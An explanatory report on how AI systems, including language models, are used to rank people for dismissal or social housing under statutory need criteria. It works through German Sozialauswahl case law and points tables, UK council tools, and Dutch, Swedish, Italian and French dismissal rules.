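# Training AI Systems to Rank People by the Social-Need Criteria the Law Prescribes

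## Laws that rank people by need, and what it means for a model to follow them

Some laws determine whom to protect first when there are too few jobs, homes or benefits for everyone. They require an employer or public office to rank people by specified facts, such as age, length of service or number of dependants. Each of these facts is a statutory criterion. Employers and public offices now give parts of this work to AI systems, including language models. These are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer almost any question in ordinary language, including who should come first.

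Under German employment law, an employer cutting jobs for business reasons has to weigh workers' length of service, age, duties to support dependants and severe disability, and should dismiss whoever depends least on the job. German lawyers call this duty *Sozialauswahl*, or social selection. Working speed is not on the statutory list. In *Die betriebsbedingte Kündigung*, a lecture on such dismissals, Kramer (2026) imagines a company that has to cut one production job. The candidates include a widow of 61 with 15 years' service and no dependent children, and a married man of 31 with two years' service and three children. If the choice comes down to these two, age and service favour keeping the widow, while dependants favour keeping the father. The Act does not specify how to weigh a child against a year of service.

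### Who qualifies and who comes first

Ranking compares people who have each already been found eligible, and it becomes pressing when there are many of them. Cornwall Council's *Call to make the housing register fairer is backed by councillors* puts the county's housing register at around 25,000 households, up from 9,000 in March 2020. About 500 new applications arrive each month and about 120 households get a home. Even if the council checked every application perfectly, it would still have to decide who gets the next 120 homes.

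A reviewer can find an eligibility error by checking one file against the rule, but may find a ranking error only by comparing two files.

Some of the AI in British public offices neither decides who is eligible for help nor ranks people. MHCLG Digital's *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026), from the English housing ministry, describes a three-month trial with nine councils in which a tool drafted housing plans for homeless people, answered questions about a case and searched for similar ones. Officers still assessed eligibility themselves. A system at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) comes closer to ranking. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* reports that the system reads about 25,000 letters a day and produces a shortlist of people who may be vulnerable. It is not used to decide who is entitled to a benefit, but staff see the people on the shortlist sooner.

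### Four forms of law

The German rule lists four facts and no others. The Act, as reproduced by the Bundesagentur für Arbeit (the federal employment agency), makes a dismissal unjustified if the employer did not consider these facts or did not consider them "sufficiently". It gives no other guidance on how much each fact should count.

A points scheme removes that uncertainty by turning each criterion into a number. *2 AZR 42/10* (2011), a judgment of Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), sets out the scheme that a pet-food maker agreed with its works council, the elected body that represents staff, before cutting 31 jobs. Each year of age earned one point, up to 55. Each of the first ten years of service earned one point and each later year two. Each dependent child added four points, a dependent spouse four, and disability five or more. Under this scheme Kramer's widow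 has 75 points. The father has 49 if his wife has no income, so he would lose his job. (The company in fact compared people only within age bands, so it would not have compared these two.) Public bodies also use scores. In Los Angeles, as *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) recounts, a federal requirement to prioritise homeless people by vulnerability led to a questionnaire that scored people from 0 to 17, and the scores set their place in the queue for housing.

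Social housing rules more often use priority classes, which are groups that come ahead of others, with or without an order inside each group. Nation.Cymru's *Housing allocation changes considered to prioritise those most in need* (2026) reports a proposal in Cardiff to move families up the list if overcrowding is making their health worse. The city has around 9,600 households waiting and about 1,400 homes to let each year, so moving one group up pushes others back, possibly by years, even though their own circumstances haven't changed.

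The loosest laws require the decision-maker to consider need but let them decide how to weigh the criteria and, in part, which criteria to use. Austrian employers must take "social hardship" into account when they select people for dismissal. *Selection of employees for (collective) dismissals* (2015), an entry in a database run by Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, gives examples of factors that may influence social hardship: the likely length of unemployment, lower future income, health and tenure.

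Real systems mix these forms. The pet-food maker, for example, used a table to apply a statute that doesn't contain one. For automation, the important difference is how much of the answer the legal text fixes. Once the facts are known, a spreadsheet can calculate the result of a points scheme, but the Austrian duty would leave most of the judgement to the program.

### Where AI already comes in

Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues write in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a guide for employers from the German digital industry association Bitkom, that AI tools can help with several steps of ending someone's employment, including social selection, calculating severance pay and drafting the letter of dismissal. The guide doesn't count the firms that use AI this way, but the number is probably small. In Bitkom's 2025 survey, 36 per cent of German firms used AI, and 14 per cent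 of those used it in human resources, or about one firm in twenty overall. German law also provides for some human oversight. The works council must approve guidelines for selecting staff even if AI helped to write them, and employees can in principle object to a decision that no human has checked.

American managers report much heavier use. *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,000 managers at larger US companies, which the careers site ResumeTemplates.com commissioned. It found that 59 per cent used AI to help decide whom to lay off, and 43 per cent had at least occasionally let it decide with no human review. The survey included only managers who already used AI in decisions about their staff and relied on their own accounts, so the figures do not apply to managers in general. Such surveys also reveal little about what "use" means.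 Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) noted that managers in an earlier survey might be organising data for performance reviews or asking ChatGPT whom to lay off next.

Among the American managers who used AI for layoffs, 80 per cent had it consider performance, 32 per cent tenure and 14 per cent age. HR Dive, a trade publication, quotes the careers site's strategist warning that age discrimination is illegal. German law requires employers to consider age in a social selection, but an American employer who considers it in layoffs risks a lawsuit. A model trained on text from both countries has been exposed to these conflicting rules.

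The London borough of Newham has built a prototype called Domus, which uses a language model to list the 20 households that best match each temporary home, according to Jessel in *The London borough using AI to solve temporary accommodation allocations*. This job takes an officer about three hours. Officers review every match. Newham Council also states that its staff make or review all decisions affecting people's rights, and that AI may help them see which cases need attention sooner.

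### How a model comes to prefer some people

A language model tends to favour certain answers before anyone shows it a statute. These tendencies come from two stages of training. In the first, pre-training, developers have the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers after each error. The text includes court judgments, novels, newspaper columns and online arguments about who deserves a council flat, so those numbers come to reflect patterns in how people write about the deserving and the undeserving. In the second stage, developers train the model on judgements of what a good answer looks like. People write sample answers or pick the better of two; in some methods, another model picks, guided by written principles. Training then makes the approved kind of answer more likely.

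A learned preference is a tendency to favour some people over others that a model acquires during training and shows without instruction. No one enters a rule that, for example, a child counts for four points. The preference may come from the training text, from the judgements used in training, or from training for equal treatment, which can conflict with a statute that makes age a criterion.

The mechanism is easier to see in simpler systems. The DWP letter scanner runs on a small language model that, in the department's words, works "without any manually assigned feature weighting or rules". It turns each theme, such as financial hardship, into a short statement and estimates whether the letter implies it. An older kind of model sorts around two million online messages from benefit claimants a month. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* explains that this model looks for words and phrases and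 multiplies each by a weight it learned from 53,635 messages staff had flagged as urgent and more than five million others. Staff had flagged only messages that contained particular key words, so the model could have learned from urgent messages without those words as if they were non-urgent. Neither system ranks people under a statute, but a chat model can inherit gaps in human judgement in the same way, from far more material and with no list of key words to inspect.

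A learned preference does not always produce wrong answers. A model that favours parents of young children will often agree with German law. But it may favour them just as strongly where the statute gives children little or no weight, and cases where the preference and the law agree will not reveal this. There is little evidence on how strong such preferences are when models rank people under a statute. The closest published experiments are in *Street-Level AI* (2025), in which language models ranked homeless households in St. Louis.

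### Faithful application

A model applies the law faithfully if it ranks people by the facts the law names, gives those facts weights the law allows, and uses nothing the law excludes. It can fail at any one of these while doing well on the other two.

A model has to count the facts the law names, in the sense the law gives them. In *2 AZR 67/16* (2017), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) considered an employers' association that had dismissed a lawyer born in 1947, who had worked there since 1981 and already drew a full state pension. The association kept a colleague born in 1979 who had a child to support. The regional court sided with the older man, partly because of his age, but the Federal Labour Court overturned that ruling. It reasoned that the law lists age because older people find it harder to get new work, and that a pension provides a lasting income to replace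 the wage. It therefore found that, on the criterion of age, he was clearly *less* in need of protection than she was. A model that has learned to treat older people as needier would repeat the regional court's mistake.

Facts outside the list must not count. In *Betriebsbedingte Änderungskündigung* (2015), the Bundesarbeitsgericht ruled out additional factors and allowed other information only where it bears directly on one of the four. A wife's earnings can be considered, for example, because they affect how much support her husband owes her. A common precaution is to delete facts that should not count, and Newham removes names, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the data before matching. Deletion can help exclude these facts, but the remaining ones may still hint at them, and deletion does nothing to ensure that the remaining facts count properly.

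The weights must also be lawful, and the 2015 case was decided on this point. A games company wanted to cut one employee's job from 38.75 hours a week to ten. It chose to cut the hours of a married father of two with six years' service rather than those of a single, childless colleague with nine. The company argued that she was ahead on two criteria, age and service, and he on only one. The court ruled that the company went beyond what the law allows, because the size of each difference matters. She was about a year and a half older and had three more years of service, while he had three people to support.

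### What counts as a correct ranking

Under the same judgment, employers need not make the "best possible" selection, and it is irrelevant whether a judge would have chosen differently. Only an employee who is *clearly* more in need of protection can overturn the choice, so for many pairs of people either order is lawful. The range of lawful rankings consists of every ranking that a correct application of the law could produce. Each permitted set of weights yields a ranking, and together these rankings make up the range, but German law does not list the permitted sets.

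We can see the effect by applying two real points schemes to an invented pair of employees. The first scheme is the pet-food maker's, and the second comes from a 2012 judgment in the legal database Omnilex (2012). The second scheme counts age only from 20 and gives five points for a child instead of four. In this example, the parent's partner earns a living and neither employee is disabled.

| | Aged 44, 9 years' service, no children | Aged 37, 3 years' service, 3 children |
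|---|---|---|
| First scheme | 44 + 9 = 53 | 37 + 3 + 12 = 52 |
| Second scheme | 24 + 9 = 33 | 17 + 3 + 15 = 35 |

The parent loses the job under the first scheme and the childless colleague loses it under the second. The gaps are only one and two points, so it is hard to see how either is clearly more in need. Kramer's pair is less evenly balanced. On the pet-food maker's table, the father would overtake the widow only if each of his four dependants counted for more than ten and a half points. It is uncertain whether a court would accept such a weighting, but Haufe's *Betriebsbedingte Kündigung; Sozialauswahl; Wiedereinstellung* summarises a decision under an earlier version of the Act in which the judges let an employer and works council put the main weight on dependants.

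Priority classes also allow more than one ranking. If ten households are split evenly between a higher and a lower class, and no rule sets the order within each class, 14,400 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings respect the classes.

Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, only works here for pairs where the law permits a single order, as with the father at the games company. For other pairs, a tester who picks one ranking as the answer key will mark lawful answers as errors. Using a points table as the key does not solve this, because it only measures agreement with whoever chose the points. The Federal Labour Court accepts that a recognised table may indicate that a selection was sufficient, but does not let courts use one to redo the selection. If the tester instead counts every lawful answer as correct, a model could use all the leeway in favour of one group and still score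 100 per cent.

Newham's accuracy figures depend heavily on what counts as a correct list. Jessel reports that trials found Domus 89.2 per cent accurate, and that the team wanted 95 per cent before live testing. The council's head of AI put the existing method, officers with spreadsheets, at "less than 60%". Neither figure comes with an explanation of what counted as correct. The standard almost certainly wasn't the officers' own lists, because they would then have scored far higher. If it was a fixed set of matching criteria, someone at the council decided how much weight to give a spare bedroom relative to a nearby clinic, and the 89.2 per cent measures agreement with that decision. And where forty households suit a flat about equally well, many different lists of 20 would be correct.

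## Dismissals in Germany: four facts that must count and no fixed weights

Section 1(3) to (5) of Germany's Dismissal Protection Act (*Kündigungsschutzgesetz*) governs how an employer chooses whom to dismiss when it has an urgent business reason for cutting jobs. The rules protect people who have worked for the firm for more than six months. Under the text in the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Kündigungsschutzgesetz (KSchG)*, the employer must identify employees in comparable jobs, weigh the four facts about each of them, and decide whether the firm has good reason to keep someone who would otherwise be dismissed. A dismissed employee can demand the reasons for the choice. If the works council has agreed to the weights, or to a list naming the employees to be dismissed, a court examines the result much less closely.

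### Who competes with whom

An employer may compare only people who could take over one another's work. In the pet-food maker's case of 2011, the Bundesarbeitsgericht asked whether the person whose job was disappearing could do the job of a colleague who would otherwise stay. The answer depends on skills, knowledge and the tasks in the employment contract. The employee operated production machines and wanted the warehouse, workshop and quality-control staff included in the comparison. Her employer replied that these colleagues had trained as fitters or electricians and repaired the machines she ran. She didn't dispute this in any detail, and the court accepted the narrower group.

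Guidelines agreed with the works council cannot define the group of comparable employees in a way that breaks the law, but someone still has to decide the borderline cases. The metal company in the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZR 520/11* (2012) treated people as comparable only if they could learn the other job within twelve weeks. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot later, because a program can rank everyone on the list correctly and still pick the wrong person if the colleague who should have been dismissed was never on it.

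### No fact comes first

The Bundesarbeitsgericht held in the games company's case in 2015 that none of the four facts has priority over the others. It compared the two employees' length of service by both the gap in years and the ratio. It did not think nine years against six made much difference, but added that the same three-year lead might have weighed more if the father had worked there for a shorter time. A table that gives one point per year cannot reflect this, because four years against one produces the same three-point gap as nine against six.

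Older judgments apply a different rule. When the Bundesarbeitsgericht decided *Soziale Auswahl bei Kündigungen mit Hilfe eines Punkteschemas* in January 1990, the Act referred to "social considerations" without listing them. The court inferred from the Act's provisions on severance pay that the legislature ranked service above age. It also required employers to look at each individual case after adding up the points. It sent the dispute back partly because the regional court had made no findings on the employee's eye condition or his payments to a son at university.

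Since 2004, need has depended only on the four facts. A language model was probably trained on judgments from before and after 2004, and the wording of the older ones doesn't show that the law has since changed.

### Four employees and three tables

Employers kept using the points scheme from the 1990 case. In *Punktetabelle Falllösung*, a teaching sheet from Leipzig University, Boemke notes the same table in a 2002 judgment, and the pet-food maker's scheme is a close copy of it. Both schemes give one point for each year of age and service (two from the eleventh year of service), four per child and five for a disability of up to 50 per cent. The main differences are that the 1990 table gives eight points for a spouse instead of four, and none for service after the age of 55.

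The company in the Bundesarbeitsgericht case had to choose between two engineers. One was 55, with 13 years' service, a wife and one child, and had 83 points. The other was 39, with 25 years' service, a wife and two children, and had 95. The regional court thought the table unlawful because it valued service at twice the rate of age. The Bundesarbeitsgericht looked at a whole career instead. Someone who joins at 20 and stays until 55 gets 60 points for service and 55 for age, which the judges considered almost equal.

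The example has four invented employees, A to D, with comparable jobs. The 2000 table, also from Boemke's sheet, gives one point per year of service, three for a spouse, three per child and five for a disability of up to 50 per cent. For age, it gives three points up to 40, six up to 50 and eight up to 57. The metal company's 2012 table gives half a point per year of age, two per year of service, five for a spouse, five per child and ten for a severe disability.

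| Employee | 1990 table | 2000 table | 2012 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 52, 6 years' service, single | 58 | 14 | 38 |
| B: 38, 12 years' service, married, two children | 68 | 24 | 58 |
| C: 34, 3 years' service, married, three children | 57 | 18 | 43 |
| D: 45, 9 years' service, single, one child, 50 per cent disability | 63 | 23 | 55.5 |

(The last column uses completed years of age. The company counted years begun, which would add half a point to nearly everyone and leave the order as it is.)

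C has the lowest total on the 1990 table and would be the first to lose their job, but A would be first on the other two. A is 18 years older than C and has three more years of service, while C has a spouse and three children. A's advantages are worth 21 points on the 1990 table and C's are worth 20. On the 2012 table they are worth 15 and 20, because a year of age counts for half as much and a child counts for more. If the firm has to cut two jobs, A and C would lose theirs under all three tables.

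Whether both answers are lawful depends on how the court treated the metal company's scheme. The Bundesarbeitsgericht overturned the regional court's ruling on another point and sent the case back with guidance, without finally deciding whether the dismissal was valid. In its view, the company and works council had not given age an unreasonably high weight. They had weighted service much more heavily than age, which the court also considered compatible with the statute. The court applied the looser review used for agreed lists of names, so its guidance doesn't prove that an employer could impose the same table alone.

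Even so, the court has let stand two tables that rank A and C in opposite orders, and both orders are very probably lawful. Every table ranks B and D above A and C. A model that chose B or D for the first dismissal would need weights quite unlike those in any of these tables.

### Keeping someone the firm needs

An employer may leave people out of the social selection if the firm has a legitimate interest in keeping them, for example because of their knowledge, skills or performance. In a judgment on this exception, the Bundesarbeitsgericht required employers to weigh that interest against the interest of the needier employee who would lose their job instead, although the wording of the exception suggests that the people kept drop out before the comparison starts. The more the needier employee depends on the job, the stronger the firm's reasons have to be. So the employer has to know how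 the two employees compare on the four facts before making the exception.

Suppose C is the only person who can set up an important machine. Keeping C and dismissing A would override a gap of one point on the 1990 table, while dismissing B instead would override a gap of eleven points, and a court would expect a much better reason for that. In the same judgment, the court held that an employee's frequent illness is not enough by itself to justify keeping a colleague who needs the job less.

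Performance therefore counts only at this step. If a model receives complete personnel files and a single instruction to rank them, a good appraisal might raise someone's score for need, and the finished ranking would not show that this had happened.

### What the works council's agreement changes

Under subsection (4), a collective agreement or an agreement with the works council can set the relative weights of the four facts. A court may then reject those weights only for gross error. Under subsection (5), if the employer and works council agree on a restructuring and name the employees to be dismissed, the court presumes a business reason for the dismissals and reviews the selection only for gross error. The presumption and the limited review no longer apply if circumstances change substantially after the agreement.

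An error is gross if it is obvious and serious and the agreement lacks any social balance. According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Sozialauswahl* (2008), the legislature left the employer and the works council so much discretion because it trusted them to use it sensibly, since they have opposing interests and both know the firm.

The metal company's case shows roughly how much room this leaves. The man who sued, a 41-year-old crane driver with a wife, four children and 18 years' service, had 82 points. An older colleague, whom he thought the firm should have dismissed before him, had 83. Without the points for age, the crane driver would have led by almost six. The Bundesarbeitsgericht still saw little sign of an obvious error, because the colleague had two more years of service and a recognised severe disability.

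Employers who act alone have less freedom. The games company cited a 2009 judgment that had accepted a points scheme, but the Bundesarbeitsgericht refused to apply that result because the earlier case had involved an agreement and the gross-error test. The court also mentioned a view, held by some lawyers and one local court, that an employer's own table is disproportionate if a child counts as much as two years of service and two years of age. Whether a ranking is lawful can therefore depend on whether a works council signed it, and anyone who tests a model on German cases has to say whether one did.

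An agreement does not remove the employee's right to ask for reasons. The employer must then explain the considerations it actually relied on, though it need not hand over everyone's data. If it gives no answer or an incomplete one, an employee who has no other information need only assert in court that less needy colleagues kept their jobs. An employer who had asked a language model for a ranking and kept only the answer would find it hard to explain its considerations.

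### Age protects people only up to a point

All three tables give older people at least as many points as younger ones, which becomes wrong near retirement. In *Sozialauswahl* (2017), the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that the employers' association had to count its pensioned lawyer's age against him. Age counts against anyone who can claim the standard state pension, whether or not they have claimed it and whatever its size. Service, dependants and disability still count and may outweigh age in the older person's favour. The court left open whether the dismissal was valid, because it was not yet certain that the association needed one lawyer fewer.

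A later ruling, *6 AZR 31/22* of December 2022, moved the cutoff earlier. According to ADVANT Beiten's *Social selection* (2023), employers *may* count age against someone who already draws an old-age pension or can draw one within two years of the planned end of the job. The only exception is a pension for severely disabled people. Simmons & Simmons' *Age as ambivalent criterion in social selection* (2023) specifies that the pension available within those two years must be free of deductions.

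The difference between *had to* and *may* matters for a program. Once someone can claim the standard pension, the law fixes how their age counts. In the two years before that, the law allows a choice, so more rankings are lawful.

The employee in the 2022 case was a woman born in 1957. According to Baker Tilly's *Near-term retirement may be taken into account when terminating employment for* (2023), she had worked for the same company for 48 years when it became insolvent. On the 1990 table she would have had about 125 points for age and service, the maximum. The points for age stop rising at 55 but never fall, so a program that applied the table mechanically would rank her among the last to be dismissed. To handle such cases, the program needs data on when each person can claim a pension, which kind of pension, and the date the job will end.

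Old texts are also misleading about early pensions. In 1990 the court could still cite a statute that barred employers from counting an early pension against someone in a social selection, but the legislature deleted the comparable provision with effect from 1998.

### What personnel records leave out

The 2008 case arose when a maker of spare parts for vehicle electronics moved production to India and agreed to cut 37 of 70 jobs at one site. The list for dismissal included a packer, separated from her husband, whose two children aged eight and 18 lived with her. The employer took the number of children from each person's tax card, and hers showed one. This gave her 52 points instead of the 56 she would have had with both children counted, and everyone with fewer than 54.75 lost their job.

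The Bundesarbeitsgericht pointed out that the Act refers to maintenance duties, meaning duties under family law, and that a tax entry is only limited evidence of them. It was therefore inclined to think that the actual duties count. An employer can rely on the data it knows unless it has reason to doubt them. The court left the question open because it could decide the case without answering it.

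A program that ranks employees will often get its data from payroll. The pet-food maker and the metal company also used tax data to count children. The packer argued that this method disadvantaged separated and divorced parents, because they would have to get their tax entries changed to receive their points. If the second child is missing from its data, a model cannot correct the error by reasoning better about need.

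Only the facts at the time of the dismissal count. The crane driver's fifth child was born shortly afterwards, too late to add to his duties. He had also applied for recognition as severely disabled, but the authorities had assessed his degree of disability at only 30, and his claim was still before the courts. The metal company's scheme gave ten points to workers with a degree of at least 50 or a formally equivalent status, and none to anyone else.

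A spouse's income is harder to deal with. The father at the games company had a wife who took home about €300 a month. The Bundesarbeitsgericht agreed with the regional court that nobody should speculate about whether she would find better-paid work. A higher income could at most have reduced the weight of his duty to support her, because her duty to support him could not count against him. Otherwise, employers might have to dismiss people because they were married, which would be incompatible with the constitution's protection of marriage. The court added that counting both spouses' incomes could indirectly discriminate against women.

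In a German social selection, a partner's high pay can only reduce the credit for one dependant. A model that reads about a well-paid partner may instead conclude that the household will manage, which is a reasonable way to think about need in everyday terms.

### Mistakes that leave a dismissal standing

The packer lost her case, even though the correct number of children would have put her above the cut-off. The Bundesarbeitsgericht compared her with the colleague who had 54.75 points and had kept her job. That colleague was 13 years older, had three fewer years of service and supported one child. The court considered the age difference relevant to finding new work and thought it almost made up for the packer's second child and longer service. The packer's lead of 1.25 points was too small to make the selection grossly faulty.

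This follows from a general rule that an employer fulfils its duty if the *result* of the selection is acceptable, even if the method was not. The court referred to its earlier case law, including *2 AZR 812/05* of November 2006. A mistake in the points therefore does not void a dismissal if the same people would have been on the list without it. In the packer's case, the employer's mistake did change who was dismissed, but the dismissal stood because the resulting choice was also acceptable.

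The Bundesarbeitsgericht reached a similar conclusion about the pet-food maker. If the employer had wrongly ignored one of the machine operator's children, counting that child would have put her only marginally ahead of the first colleague who stayed. The employer would still have considered the four facts "sufficiently", so the argument did not depend only on the gross-error test.

When assessing a model, the lawfulness of the outcome and the accuracy of the count are therefore separate questions, though a points table combines them. A court asks whether the employee should clearly have stayed. A developer also wants to know whether the model counted the children correctly, because the same mistake could matter in the next case, where the gap is wider. A tester who records only whether the outcome was lawful would not detect the child missing from the packer's count.

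### Is it discrimination to count age?

EU Directive 2000/78 prohibits age discrimination at work, and a ranking that gives points for age treats younger people worse because they are young. The crane driver made this objection to his older colleague's points. In 2011, in the pet-food maker's case, the Bundesarbeitsgericht had already accepted that counting age is unequal treatment, but considered it lawful. The directive allows unequal treatment by age if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate social aim, and it expressly mentions special dismissal conditions that protect older workers.

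The Act doesn't state its aim of protecting people with poorer job prospects, so the judges inferred it from a provision, since repealed, in Germany's equal-treatment law. They accepted that age is a crude measure of a person's chances of finding work, but thought that any individual forecast would also have to rely on probabilities. They thought that keeping a job protects people better than support programmes for older jobseekers or bans on discrimination in hiring.

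Critics had replied that employment among the over-50s was not especially low and that older people stayed unemployed about as long as others. The court answered that the employment rate doesn't measure what happens to someone who loses a job late in life. This is a fair answer to the first point but does little to answer the second, since the length of unemployment bears directly on the question. Here the judges relied on general experience that older people find it harder to change jobs. The older engineer in the 1990 case was an exception. At 55 he had already signed a contract to run another firm's technical office, which he gave up after his wife's heart attack.

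Another objection is that age counts twice, because older employees also tend to have longer service. The court replied that counting service has a separate purpose, to reward loyalty, and sometimes helps the younger person. The 39-year-old engineer with 25 years' service is an example. In the games company's case, the court acknowledged that the two criteria together can favour older people disproportionately, and it allowed judges to take this into account when they weigh dependants. It decided the question of EU law without referring it to the European Court of Justice, because it considered that court's earlier judgments clear enough.

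The Act also lets employers limit the effect of age by dividing staff into age groups to preserve a balanced workforce. The pet-food maker used four groups, 25 to 34, 35 to 44, 45 to 54 and over 55, which held 23, 34, 32 and 11 per cent of the staff. A proportional split of its 31 dismissals comes to roughly seven, eleven, ten and three, and the points then determine who is dismissed within each group. Without the groups, the firm would have lost more than half of its staff aged 25 to 35 and nearly everyone under 30.

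With age groups, A and C would no longer be compared with each other. A would compete with D and others aged 45 to 54, while C would compete only with people under 35, among whom a spouse and three children would probably put C near the top. Age groups can also work against older people, because someone just inside a higher group may lose their job while a slightly younger colleague with otherwise identical facts keeps theirs.

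The Bundesarbeitsgericht allows employers some discretion in drawing age groups, but none in dividing the dismissals among them. In its *Betriebsbedingte Kündigung* (2015), a company planned to dismiss 156 of 368 assembly workers, or 42.4 per cent, but the share in individual groups ranged from 37.29 to 58.33 per cent. The judges described the proportional split as plain arithmetic and disregarded the age groups.

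The company argued that the woman who had sued would have lost her job anyway, because she ranked tenth from the bottom in a group of 30 that had to lose 15. This argument failed because the court now compared her with all 368. She was born in 1953 and had worked there since 1992, while childless colleagues in their early thirties without a severe disability had kept their jobs. Her dismissal was void. A short program could have caught this error before the company sent any dismissal letters.

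The consequences of age discrimination in a dismissal depend on the size of the firm. The Bundesarbeitsgericht (2010) ruled that a discriminatory points scheme does not invalidate an agreed list of names and can at most make the selection grossly faulty. The Act's rules on social selection do not cover small firms, where a dismissal that discriminates by age is void under the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Kündigung im Kleinbetrieb* (2015).

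## Dismissals in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden: the same people, other results

German employers may divide their staff into age groups before choosing whom to dismiss. Dutch employers must do so, and within each group they choose by length of service alone. Swedish employers go by length of service without age groups, while French and Italian employers also consider what each person contributes to the firm.

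This section applies the four countries' laws to employees A to D from the German example, assuming that they all have permanent contracts and interchangeable jobs at the same site. A is 52 and single, with six years' service. B is 38 and married with two children, and has 12 years' service. C is 34 and married with three children, and has three years' service. D is 45, 50 per cent disabled and a single parent of one child, with nine years' service.

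### The Netherlands: someone else's birthday can decide

Dutch employers usually need permission from UWV, the employee insurance agency, before they dismiss anyone for business reasons. UWV's *Uitvoeringsregels ontslag om bedrijfseconomische redenen* (2023) explains how to choose who is dismissed. The employer first lets go agency workers and other outside staff, then people past state pension age, on-call workers without fixed hours and people whose temporary contracts end within 26 weeks. If that isn't enough, the employer divides the remaining staff into five age bands: 15 to 24, 25 to 34, 35 to 44, 45 to 54, and 55 or over. It dismisses people from each band roughly in proportion to the band's size, starting with those who have the shortest service. Having children or a spouse doesn't affect the order.

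A and D are both in the band from 45 to 54, while B and C are each alone in theirs. To find a band's share, the employer divides the number of people in it by the total and multiplies by the number of jobs being cut. For one job, A and D's band gets 2 ÷ 4 × 1 = 0.5 and the other two get 0.25 each. The band with the largest fraction loses someone, and A goes first because A has three years less service than D. UWV issued a new edition of its rules in July 2025, but the addition was a chapter on business transfers, according to the notice in the official gazette, Staatscourant's *Besluit tot wijziging van het Besluit uitvoeringsregels ontslag om bedrijfseconomische redenen 2015* (2025).

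Changing one person's age near the edge of a band can change who is dismissed. If D were 44, D and B would share a band, and that band would have the largest fraction. D would then be dismissed first, and A would keep their job for now, although nothing about A has changed. If D stayed 45 and A were 55, each of the four would be alone in a band, and the fractions would be equal. The rules then pool the tied bands and dismiss the person with the shortest service, who is C.

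D's birthday also changes the order of A and C. If D is 45, A goes before C. If D is 44, C goes second, after D, because A's and C's bands tie and C has less service. The order of A and C under the Dutch rule therefore depends on who else is on the list. This is a problem for any system that builds its ranking from pairwise comparisons, by combining many answers to the question of which of two people comes first.

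Disability can matter too, but differently than in Germany. The employer may skip a disabled employee and dismiss the next person in the same band. If D were 44 and the employer did this, B would be dismissed first, despite having the longest service of the four. The exemption covers specific legal categories, such as people whom UWV has found unable to earn the minimum wage without support. Knowing that D has a 50 per cent disability isn't enough to tell whether D qualifies.

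An employer may also keep someone with special knowledge or skills whose departure would hurt the business too much, but better performance in the ordinary job isn't enough. One of UWV's examples is an employee of a small firm who can stand in for its only driver because no other colleague has a lorry licence. Staatscourant's *Ontslagregeling* (2015), the underlying regulation, contains a separate exception for above-average performers. This exception applies only if a collective agreement allows it and the employer has appraised staff regularly, and it covers at most 10 per cent of those facing dismissal. The regulation rounds this number up, so an employer cutting one job could exempt one person.

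Until March 2006, the Netherlands used plain last in, first out for collective dismissals, so C would have been dismissed first, as C is in Sweden today.

### Sweden: a simple order and three exemptions

Under section 22 of the *Employment Protection Act (1982:80)*, in the Government Offices of Sweden's translation, employees with more total service keep their jobs ahead of those with less. If two people have equal service, the older one stays. Age otherwise matters only for employees aged 69 or over, who lose their priority. C is therefore dismissed first, despite having three children, followed by A, D and B.

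Before drawing up this list, the employer may exempt up to three people it considers particularly important to the business. This changes little in a large workforce, but with four employees it lets the employer choose anyone for dismissal. If it exempts A, C and D, then B, who has served for 12 years, is the first to go. Verksamt's *Termination of employment due to shortage of work*, official guidance for businesses, adds that employers don't have to explain the exemptions. Employees can't challenge them under the Act, though they can under discrimination law. An employer that has exempted anyone must wait three months before doing so again.

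The right to exempt three people has applied to all employers only since October 2022. L&E Global (2022), an alliance of employment law firms, reported the change while the reform was pending. Older texts can therefore mislead a model here, as they can in Germany.

If D has special duties because of a reduced capacity for work, section 23 gives D priority for continued work, provided this causes the employer no serious inconvenience. With three jobs to cut, D could stay and B would go instead. Employers and unions can also agree on a different order, so the statute alone may not give the right answer for a particular workplace.

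The official guidance and the Act don't quite match on the remedy for dismissing employees in the wrong order. According to Verksamt, such a dismissal may be declared invalid. Section 34 of the Act excludes that remedy if the only complaint is a breach of the priority rules, which leaves the employee with damages. If a developer gave a model only the guidance, the model could repeat the error and cite an official source for it.

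### Italy: what the firm needs is part of the ranking

Italian employers first have to try to reach an agreement with the unions. If there is none, article 5 of Law 223/1991, reproduced in the University of Ferrara's *Licenziamento collettivo*, requires them to consider family burdens, seniority, and technical, production and organisational needs together. The list includes neither age nor disability.

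On family and service alone, B and D wouldn't be dismissed first under any sensible weighting, because each has more service and more dependants than A. That leaves A, who has three more years of service than C, and C, who has a spouse and three children. If the employer adds up points, C goes first only if a year of service counts for more than a child. Most people would probably dismiss A first, but the article doesn't fix the weights.

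The firm's needs can overturn this result. Foroeuropeo's *Riduzione e criteri di scelta del personale* summarises a 2021 decision in which Italy's Court of Cassation held that employers must assess all the criteria together but may let technical and production needs prevail if they can justify doing so. If B lacked a skill that the remaining work required, B might lose the job despite 12 years' service and two children. In Italy, unlike in Germany, these needs are part of the selection itself, so a program can't produce even a provisional ranking from personal facts alone.

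A union agreement can replace the whole list with a single criterion. ANCE's *Licenziamento collettivi* (2006), a note from the builders' association, reports a Court of Cassation judgment that allowed an agreement to use only closeness to a pension. The court required that the criterion produce a single ranking and leave no discretion in applying or checking it. Some lower courts had disagreed. Under such an agreement A, the oldest, would be the most likely to be dismissed first, although the employer would need pension records to be sure. The reasoning resembles that of the German courts on pensioners, but the Italian agreement could ignore every other fact about A.

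### France: the law leaves the weights to the employer, within limits

Under Article L1233-5 of the Labour Code, reproduced in French Business Law's *Article L1233-5*, the employer sets the dismissal criteria after consulting the staff committee if no collective agreement sets them. The criteria must include family responsibilities (especially those of single parents), length of service, characteristics that make it hard to find new work (notably disability and older age), and professional qualities within each job category. The employer can give one criterion more weight as long as it takes account of the others.

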